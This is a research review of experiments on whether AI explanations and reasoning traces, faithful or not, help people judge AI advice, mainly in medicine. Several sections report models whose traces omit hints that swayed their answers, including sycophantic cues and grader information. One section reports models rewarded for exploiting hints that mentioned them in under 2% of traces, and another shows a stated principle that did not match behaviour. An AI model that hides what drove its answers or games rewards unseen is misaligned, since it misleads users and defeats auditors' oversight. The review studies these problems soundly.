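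| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

People shown GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses far more often than people shown lists, but no more often than people shown short answers. They did better than the short-answer group partly because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The groups also saw wrong diagnoses for different patients, so their rejection rates are hard to compare.

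The researchers tried to correct for the difference in advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had a significant advantage after they statistically adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. But it had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. They note that this second test excluded the cases where AI help made a larger difference. Like Kayser and colleagues, they judged whether explanations were correct, not whether they were faithful, so the experiment does not show whether faithful reasoning helps more.

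The format of an explanation can also change trust without improving decisions. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions with an AI whose explanations appeared as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors trusted the AI most with highlighted text and reported the least mental effort with decision trees. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, but it was already above 95% on average, so there was little room for improvement.

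### What the reviews count

Reviews of this research can give a more favourable impression than the experiments above. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, examined 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that directly measured trust or confidence, 24 found an improvement, as did 23 of the 34 that directly measured decisions.

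The second figure partly reflects the benefit of AI advice, because the review includes comparisons with clinicians who had no AI. In one of its positive examples, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. Most of the gain came from the prediction, and the heat map added no significant improvement.

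Many of the studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of them as having a high risk of bias. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) included only studies with at least 30 decision-makers and found more mixed results. Of 13 studies that tested whether explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm.

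Neither review can show whether more faithful explanations work better. Ud Din and colleagues sorted results under six headings: understanding, trust, decisions, practical usefulness, preference and safety. They had no heading for faithfulness, so their review doesn't report how many studies checked it.

Only six of the 51 studies in the review directly tested safety, which the review defines as whether explanations stop clinicians from uncritically accepting wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time on cases the researchers had chosen because it got them wrong.

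Both studies that found a benefit used explanations that made clinicians compare alternatives. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. The studies had only 10 and 16 participants, so their results are tentative, but the results fit the example of the two patients with white patches. Evidence against pneumonia could have helped the doctor recognise the collapsed lung, whereas a heat map of the patch could not.

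Larger studies have also found problems with heat maps. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heat maps did not reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had drawn the maps by hand, so the maps were not faithful to any model. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong, but also two in which explanations of wrong advice appropriately lowered clinicians' trust.

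*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, offers more encouraging evidence. It found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's ability in 11 of 57 studies. One of the 11 varied whether the AI's advice was right and found that explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. But three of the 11 also reported over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

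Very few studies have tested explanations during real care. Ud Din and colleagues found four that came close to doing so, and their results conflicted. In one, 45 emergency physicians reading chest X-rays for COVID-19 were given an accurate model's predictions and heat maps but did not change their diagnoses. In another, across three medical centres, diagnosis improved significantly.

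## Explanations and reasoning traces written by language models

A language model writes both answers and explanations by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the text so far. Suppose the hospital replaces its X-ray network with a language model that can read images, and the doctor asks why it diagnosed pneumonia. The model generates its explanation from the X-ray, its own diagnosis and the doctor's question, so it is likely to mention a white patch in the lung whether or not the patch led to the diagnosis.

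A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, comes before the answer, so it becomes part of the input for the answer. But the film is still part of the input, so the word "portable" printed on it could push the model towards a diagnosis of pneumonia at every step, including the last, without appearing in the trace.

Reasoning traces influence models' answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three models on questions for which over 99% of their responses included a particular element. The researchers then inserted hints into the traces to steer the models away from that element. DeepSeek-R1 still included it in about 26% of responses after extreme hints and 44% after plausible ones, while the two Qwen models included it in fewer than 15%.

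How much a trace matters seems to depend on the question. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes testing whether a model needs its trace from testing whether a mistake in the trace affects what follows. Its title indicates that the result depends on the difficulty of the task. A model that can answer an easy question immediately has little need for the steps it writes down.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that asking a model to explain itself can change its answer, and that the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations on different runs. An explanation of one run may therefore be a poor guide to the next run.

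### How often traces omit what mattered

Most measurements use a hint. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a clue that points to one of the options, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to that option, the clue almost certainly caused the switch, and a faithful trace should admit it:

acknowledgement rate = (answers changed by the hint whose trace admits its influence) ÷ (all answers changed by the hint)

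Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) popularized this test. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gives that paper's main results as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training type and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

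The reasoning traces disclosed some influences less often than others. When a hint exploited a model's tendency to agree with the user, the traces mentioned it only 53.9% of the time. This is worrying for a doctor who tells the model they suspect pneumonia and then reads its reasoning as a second opinion, because the reasoning may not disclose that the doctor's suspicion influenced it.

These percentages are approximate because they depend on judgments about what counts as an admission. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) gives another reason not to treat a single rate as a fixed property of a model.

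The final answer that users see may leave out information that is in the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on 10,506 answers that a hint had changed. In 55.4% of them, the trace mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. The researchers identified mentions by searching for keywords, so some of the traces may have mentioned a hint without giving it as the reason for the answer.

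Omissions look much rarer when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a sensible-looking argument each time, apparently because they were biased towards yes. The rate was up to 13% in commercial models, but only 0.37% in DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The test misses any hidden influence that leaves the two answers consistent.

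Both approaches become less useful as models improve. Mayne and colleagues point out that stronger models are misled by fewer hints and contradict themselves less, so researchers have fewer cases to examine. Most of the models in these tests are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the exact rates may already be out of date.

### Traces, summaries and arguments

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how written explanations affect people who cannot easily check an answer. They recruited 125 high school graduates online and showed them maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek-R1 were correct and earned 25 cents for each judgement they got right. Half of the answers were wrong.

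The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One showed only the answer. Another added DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace, and a third instead added a short summary of the trace, which is close to what users of OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models see. The other two added arguments written by a different model, DeepSeek-V3, which was given only the problem and the answer. One of these displays included only an argument that the answer was right, while the other included arguments for and against it.

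| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Judgements that were right | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 | 54% | – |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 21 | 60% | 57% |
| Summary of trace | 66% | 51% | 15 | 56% | 64% |
| Argument for | 74% | 58% | 16 | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 | 60% | 72% |

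Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports only part of this. One-sided arguments did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers, although much more for the right ones. But full traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so they helped people tell the two apart as much as two-sided arguments did.

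Two-sided arguments helped people reject wrong answers the most. People who saw them accepted 57.3% of answers overall, the same share as people who saw only the answer, but they accepted about seven percentage points more of the right answers and about seven fewer of the wrong ones.

These effects are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point drop amounts to about seven decisions. A simple test that treats every judgement as independent gives a p-value of about 0.3 for that drop. It gives about 0.14 for the improvement in discrimination with two-sided arguments and 0.13 for the improvement with traces.

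The researchers measured "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was lowest with two-sided arguments, at 40.9%, and highest with no explanation, at 47.3%. The other displays ranged from 41.9% to 43.9%. Every kind of explanation in this study lowered false trust on average, but which kind lowered it most remains an open question.

The last column of the table shows how often people felt that an explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Only the full trace contained text that DeepSeek-R1 produced while working out its answer, yet people rated it the least helpful. They gave the highest rating to arguments from a model that had no access to DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. People were evidently judging plausibility, as the experts did with the drawn highlights on X-rays.

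People's sense that a trace had helped them was also a poor indicator of whether it had. They accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly when they found the trace helpful, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful. A confusing trace may have been a useful warning, since a model that has difficulty with a problem may write a messier account of it. This might also explain why full traces did slightly better than summaries, which would obscure those signs of difficulty.

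Two-sided arguments may not help everyone. People who thought they could solve a problem given more time judged correctly 64% of the time with two-sided arguments and 47% with the answer alone. People who said they knew the solution immediately did better with the answer alone (80%) than with two-sided arguments (62%), perhaps because the case against a right answer made them doubt it needlessly. Few judgements came from this second group.

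### Persuasive wording

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, kept the AI's predictions the same and varied how persuasive its explanations were. Each of 320 people made 20 predictions, either about whether students would pass a class or about whether people earned above a certain income. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw an explanation it had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

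The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately, but neither happened. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), but not with extremely persuasive ones. The extremely persuasive explanations made people slower to decide, and their exaggerated language may have put people off.

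GPT-4o was right about 67% to 76% of the time on these tasks. If the explanations had raised acceptance of right and wrong predictions equally, people's accuracy should have risen slightly. It did not, and an exploratory analysis may explain why: reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Even a calmly worded explanation can therefore make people less selective, so a company would not solve the problem just by removing persuasive language.

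*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a small study. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about whom or what to trust, and were 29% more accurate and 25% more confident with a language model's explanations than without them. Explanations that consistently point to the right answer can produce such gains just by persuading people, so the study provides little evidence about how people would cope with a model that is sometimes wrong.

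### A chatbot for drone security

Language models can also describe the output of other explanation methods in words. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) built a system that detects cyberattacks on drones and asked 57 people to check 20 of its alerts, six of which were wrong. The participants had experience with AI, but the study did not require them to be drone operators.

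A third of the participants saw only the system's verdict. Another third had a dashboard with feature scores from SHAP, charts of how each feature usually affected the verdict, and tools for testing what would change it. The rest had a chatbot that ran the same tools and described the results in ordinary sentences.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the system (questionnaire) | – | 3.68 | 3.78 |
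| Trust (questionnaire) | – | 4.20 | 4.23 |
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance (switching to right advice) | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance (resisting wrong advice) | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but much of the gain could have come from following the system more often. Someone who accepted every verdict would have been right 70% of the time, almost the same as the chatbot group. But people also abandoned their own right answers when the system disagreed, and those using the chatbot kept only 11% of them.

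The chatbot group reported slightly more understanding and trust than the dashboard group but performed slightly worse. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent sentences made the advice easier to accept without checking the data. This explanation is plausible, but their significance tests compare all three groups at once, so they do not show that the chatbot group differed from the dashboard group. The test statistics for agreement and self-reliance also look about three times too large for 57 people, given how much the scores varied, possibly because the analysis counted each person several times. The overall differences would probably remain significant after a correction.

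Before the study, the researchers planned a deletion test to check that the SHAP scores were faithful. Both groups then had access to the same scores, and the experiment varied how people received them. The chatbot could still have misrepresented the scores. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a language model can distort a faithful explanation when putting it into words, for example by leaving out a factor or inventing a cause.

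### Whether self-explanations help people predict a model

Mayne and colleagues' prediction test provides the strongest evidence for written explanations. They asked 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to classify cases such as a patient's risk of heart disease and to explain their answers. The explanations raised observers' prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11% to 37%).

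To test whether any sensible explanation would work as well, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in every model family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain, and the substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Observers could therefore have learned most of the same things from another capable model's explanation, although a small part of what they learned seems to have come from information the model had about itself.

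For 5% to 15% of predictions, depending on the model, the explanation misled every observer into the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men.

The observers were five language models, not people. According to *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), an early study of this kind, researchers use models in place of people because each explanation requires predictions about several new questions, which makes human observers expensive.

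Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both kinds of observer. They showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to related questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. This gain was only about 5% of the possible improvement and could easily be due to chance. Yet the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

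In the same study, language models gained much more from the explanations than the volunteers did, by about 15 percentage points for a stronger observer and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions that the volunteers also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. A language model is therefore a poor stand-in for a person on this task.

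The volunteers' comments suggest that people predicted GPT-4's answers well when an explanation stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the new question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail that turned out to be irrelevant. For example, one person read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

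### What two-sided arguments show

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the two-sided arguments without seeing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so they could not have been faithful accounts of it. They still did as well as the full traces. If the result holds up, an explanation can improve people's discrimination even if it contains nothing about how the model reached its answer.

This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people check the answer, since a two-sided argument is about the problem and a reader can look for the weaker side. It also fits the two small medical studies in which clinicians benefited from comparing alternatives. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose using language models this way, for instance to give the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

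A language model can write an argument against any answer, even a correct one. In the example from Palod and colleagues, the AI answers a calculus problem correctly, and the argument against its answer mostly lists mistakes that someone might have made. Such an argument, like a strange-looking heat map, helps only if it tends to make people doubt wrong answers more than right ones.

The benefit also depends on how often the model is right. If people kept the acceptance rates in the table but 95% of the answers were right, about 74% of their judgements would be right with full traces and 67% with two-sided arguments, because two-sided arguments would lead them to reject more additional right answers than wrong ones. These figures are only illustrative, since people would probably accept more answers from a model they knew to be that reliable. Two-sided arguments make most sense where errors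 are common or have serious consequences.

### What auditors and developers need

Supporters of faithfulness can reply that these experiments measure the wrong thing for some users. A student or doctor mainly wants to know whether an answer is right, but a developer or auditor wants to know what produced it, because that affects whether the model will work elsewhere. For example, a two-sided argument about one patient's lungs would not reveal that the model was using the word "portable".

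The difference is clearest when a model gets the right answer for a bad reason. One of Young's hints exposed information about how a grader would mark the question. A user who got the right answer would have no complaint, but a developer would need to know that the model had used this information. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, their traces are least informative when a hint leads them to the right answer.

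Auditors have an advantage over users because they can read many traces. If a hidden influence is mentioned in 40% of the traces it affects, someone who reads one affected trace will probably miss it, but someone who reads ten has a 99% chance of finding at least one mention, assuming the omissions are independent. Imperfectly faithful traces may therefore be good enough to reveal a common fault. Baker and colleagues, whose work Young cites, similarly argue that traces can be useful for monitoring without being a perfect record.

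This advantage disappears if a model's traces almost always omit the influence. According to Young, Anthropic found that when models were rewarded in training for exploiting hints, the hints appeared in less than 2% of their traces. Even at 2%, an auditor who read ten traces would have only an 18% chance of seeing a hint mentioned. Mayne and colleagues caution that their measure describes average behaviour, which may not be enough for safety-critical uses.

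Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that faithfulness matters even for explanations meant to support practical decisions, and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". This claim is too strong for a user who treats an explanation as an argument and checks it, but reasonable for a developer who will change a model, or a regulator who will approve one, based on the explanation's account of how the model works.

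The reply still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence, because none of these experiments tested auditors or developers. Adebayo and colleagues' study of faulty dog-breed models came closest, since about half of its participants had trained a model. If faithful traces help specialists find and remove faults, ordinary users will benefit even if they never read a trace.

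## What else changes with faithfulness, and how to separate it

An experiment that compares faithful explanations with unfaithful ones may not show whether faithfulness made the difference. The table lists eight other causes that can be mistaken for an effect of faithfulness or hide one.

| Cause | Apparent benefit of faithfulness | Reason | Study where it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | Too large | The better explanations may come with better advice | Spitzer and colleagues |
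| Plausibility | Too large or too small | Unfaithful explanations may look odd, or more sensible than faithful ones | Papenmeier and colleagues |
| Explanation correctness | Too large | Scrambling an explanation also makes it wrong about the world | He and colleagues |
| Mere presence of an explanation | Too large | Almost any explanation can make advice more persuasive | Sadeghi and colleagues |
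| Completeness and workload | Usually too small | Accurate accounts of complicated models take effort to read | Kulesza and colleagues |
| User expertise | Usually too small | Experts may judge an explanation by what they already know | Han and colleagues |
| Choice of trust measure | Too large or too small | Questionnaires and behaviour can disagree | Wang and colleagues |
| Low stakes | Probably too small | People have little reason to read carefully | Spillner and colleagues |

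Several of these causes can act in the same study and partly cancel each other out, so a null result is as hard to interpret as a positive one. The direction of their effects can also depend on which outcome is measured. Long explanations may slow people down, but *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites experiments that linked more elaborate explanations to stronger over-reliance.

### How rarely researchers vary faithfulness

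*Should We Trust (X)AI?*, the 2020 guide to designing experiments, surveys 21 comparative studies of trust in AI and related questions. Seventeen of them included explanations, but only two varied fidelity. In one, by Eiband and colleagues, 30 participants trusted a system about equally whether its explanations were real or empty. Most of the 21 studies also involved low stakes, such as film recommendations or social media feeds.

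Newer reviews cover far more research but are about different questions. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Smith and colleagues searched 18,254 papers and found only 128 that reported any study with people. Their keyword search may have missed some, but even several times that number would be a small share of the papers.

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which would mean explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. This average does not separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Which studies contributed to it is also unclear, because the paper describes excluding qualitative research but counts 30 studies that used interviews or observation.

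The other 60 studies mainly used questionnaires, which may not reflect what people do. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that even measures of reliance and accuracy often fail to show when AI is useful to clinicians. One reason is that researchers usually measure performance on the AI's task, which may be only a small part of the clinician's job.

### Serious consequences

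Many of the experiments used online volunteers, games or vignettes (short written cases), and participants had little to lose in some tasks, such as judging a Eurovision song. The evidence only partly supports the reasonable expectation that people use advice more carefully when mistakes matter.

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, asked 143 students to choose between an algorithm with a 70% chance of success and human experts with a 60% chance. Each student considered one of six services and earned €4 if it succeeded. Only 51% chose the algorithm for serious tasks such as reading MRI scans, compared with 71% for less serious tasks such as forecasting the weather.

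The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would pay more attention to the odds when the consequences were grave. However, the consequences were imaginary. Every student had the same €4 at stake, and a draw from a pack of cards decided the outcome. The students also chose who should do the whole job, rather than whether to accept a particular piece of advice.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. One group saw no explanations, one saw highlights from LIME, and one saw reasons written by ChatGPT, which had no access to the model giving the advice. Everyone earned 50 cents for each right answer and, on a third of the reviews, lost 80 cents for each wrong one.

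When mistakes cost money, people spent 40% longer on their first answers, but their accuracy barely changed. The effect on reliance depended on the explanation. With LIME, people switched to right advice more often and resisted wrong advice about as well as before. With ChatGPT's reasons, they did somewhat worse at both. So higher stakes can make people more careful without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

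People were most accurate overall with ChatGPT's reasons, even though they were unfaithful. Persuasion alone can't explain this, because half the advice was wrong. ChatGPT may have written weaker arguments for the wrong answers, which would have helped people spot them.

Even professionals can behave differently in real work than in an experiment. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared how nine radiologists read the same mammograms in the clinic and later in a laboratory study. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic, and their results varied less. The study did not involve AI advice, but it suggests that laboratory experiments can give a wrong estimate of how well clinicians work without help, and so of how much help they need.

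### Time pressure

Haduong and Smith also tested a time limit. For another third of the reviews, people earned the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds. They took about 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 without a limit, and their accuracy fell slightly. People who saw ChatGPT's reasons became significantly worse at both switching to right advice and resisting wrong advice.

Haduong and Smith suggest that the time limit made people rely more on the AI. One participant reported doing this. Greater reliance would explain why people gave up more of their own correct answers, but not why they also switched to correct advice less often. Haste probably also made them less selective.

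In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affected 28 pathology experts, most of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates and explanations. For half of the images, they had only ten seconds.

The experts relied on the AI more under a time limit. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely). Those with more experience relied on it less. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether a sample had enough tumour cells for a genetic test. This happened equally often with and without the time limit.

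When experts made this kind of mistake, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes the bias more severe, but each condition had only 19 such mistakes, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone with AI help also saw explanations, so the experiment does not show whether the explanations made things better or worse.

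High-stakes work often has short deadlines. The studies suggest that high stakes can make people reluctant to use an algorithm, while short deadlines can make them rely on it. An experiment with neither could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much clinicians would rely on the same advice at work.

### Long use

Researchers usually measure trust and reliance immediately after people see an explanation, as *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out. That leaves users little time to learn which explanations to believe. The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they normally learn from continuing feedback, which the experiment did not provide.

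Field evidence is scarce. In *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr and colleagues studied logistics experts who had long worked with an AI planning system. The experts came to trust the system even though they knew it was imperfect, and their trust depended on its transparency and consistency as well as its performance. This is encouraging for explanations, but transparency is not the same as faithfulness, and the study had no comparison group that received false explanations.

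Records of software use also show reliance growing with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users let its coding agent, Claude Code, work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users did so more often. The experienced users may have learned when the agent was reliable. But people who distrusted it may also have stopped using it, leaving a more trusting group.

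### An experiment with two models

The clearest way to isolate faithfulness would be to show people the same explanation for two models, only one of which it describes accurately.

Suppose researchers build two models that advise doctors on whether a patient has pneumonia. The X-ray model relies on a white patch in the lung, and the blood model relies on a test for inflammation. Most patients have both signs or neither, so the models usually give the same advice.

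Participants begin with these ordinary patients. Each piece of advice comes with the statement "This model relies mainly on the X-ray", which is true for people using the X-ray model and false for people using the blood model. Everyone sees the same screens, so any difference between the groups at this stage must be due to chance.

The test then uses patients for whom the two signs disagree.

| Patient | X-ray | Blood test | X-ray model's advice | Blood model's advice |
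|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia with little inflammation | Patch | Normal | Pneumonia (right) | No pneumonia (wrong) |
| Partly collapsed lung | Patch | Normal | Pneumonia (wrong) | No pneumonia (right) |
| Early pneumonia | Clear | Raised | No pneumonia (wrong) | Pneumonia (right) |
| Kidney infection | Clear | Raised | No pneumonia (right) | Pneumonia (wrong) |

With equal numbers of each type of patient, both models are right half the time, but about different patients, some of whom may be easier to diagnose. Doctors may also think it more sensible to rely on an X-ray than on a blood test.

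To balance these differences, the researchers would add two groups who see "This model relies mainly on the blood test". That statement is true of the blood model and false of the X-ray model. They would then compare everyone who saw a true statement with everyone who saw a false one, so each model and each statement would appear equally often on both sides.

For each test patient, participants would predict the model's advice, see it, and make a diagnosis. Occasional SAGAT questions would test their awareness of the model, such as which evidence it uses, and of the patient, such as whether the blood test was normal. The researchers would record accuracy and, separately, how often participants accepted right and wrong advice. Some participants should skip the predictions, because guessing a model's output may change how people use the model, as it may have in the apartment-price experiments.

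A true statement could improve diagnoses by helping doctors combine the evidence. A doctor who knows that the model ignored the blood test can treat a normal result as a separate reason to doubt the advice. Otherwise, the doctor may assume that the model already took the test into account and give the result too little weight.

| Predictions with true statements | Acceptance of advice with true statements | What it would mean |
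|---|---|---|
| Better | More right advice, less wrong advice | Faithfulness improved both understanding and discrimination |
| Better | No difference | People understood the model but could not use this to judge its advice |
| Better | More advice of both kinds | Faithfulness raised reliance, which helps only if the model is usually right |
| Better | Less advice of both kinds | Faithfulness made people more suspicious, which helps only if the model is usually wrong |
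| No difference | More right advice, less wrong advice | True statements helped for some reason other than better predictions |
| No difference | No difference | People ignored the statements, or learned how the model worked from its advice |

As with the false decision tree in Minecraft, better predictions alone might show only that people had read the statement. Their answers about the patients would be more informative. If people who were given false statements remembered more about the patients, they had probably noticed that the advice did not fit the statement and started checking for themselves.

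The researchers would need to confirm what each model uses. They could withhold the blood test from the X-ray model, but that model might still learn from the word "portable" instead of the patch. To help rule this out, they could remove the patch from some images and run the model again. The experiment also compares a true statement with a completely false one. A benefit from the true statement would show that faithfulness can matter, but not that a slightly better score on a deletion test would help anyone.

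### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect an improvement in accuracy from 75% to 80%, or one more right diagnosis in every 20. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, at the usual 5% significance level. If every decision were independent, the number needed on each side of the comparison would be:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p1 × (1 − p1) + p2 × (1 − p2))]² ÷ (p2 − p1)²

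Here p1 is 0.75, p2 is 0.80, and p is their average, 0.775. The result is about 1,094 decisions per side.

Decisions by the same person are not independent, because some people are consistently better than others. The intraclass correlation, r, measures how similar one person's decisions are to each other. If each person makes m decisions, then:

people per side = n × (1 + (m − 1) × r) ÷ m

With 20 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.05, this gives 1,094 × 1.95 ÷ 20, or about 107 people per side. The two-model experiment would need about 54 people in each of its four groups. If the correlation were 0.2, it would need about 263 people per side. Even with unlimited decisions from each person, a correlation of 0.05 would still require at least about 55 people per side.

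Testing discrimination takes a larger sample, because only some of the decisions involve wrong advice. If 10 of the 20 decisions do, detecting a drop from 50% to 45% in how often people accept wrong advice would take about 227 people per group.

Many experiments have had fewer than the 214 participants needed here for the simplest comparison. The studies in the 2020 survey had a median of 160 in total. The experiment by Palod and colleagues had 25 people per display. With the same correlation of 0.05, a comparison of two displays had 80% power only if accuracy rose from 54% to about 70%. The largest rise they found was to 60%.

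Haduong and Smith came closer, with about 100 people per group and 24 decisions each, which is enough to detect a five-point difference between explanations overall. But each person made only eight decisions under each kind of pressure, so comparing explanations under time pressure alone would have taken about 185 people per group.

Researchers often choose a sample size that can detect a conventional "medium" effect, rather than the smallest difference that would matter in practice. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) did this and recruited exactly the 34 people its calculation required. A study of predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), also planned for a medium effect and recruited 209 people, more than the 179 required. Between two groups, a medium effect is half a standard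 deviation, or about 6.5 percentage points of accuracy under the assumptions used here. A study planned this way could easily miss a five-point improvement.

Jabbour's experiment showed that large samples are possible even with clinicians. But specialists are harder to recruit, and most of the medical imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed had far smaller samples.
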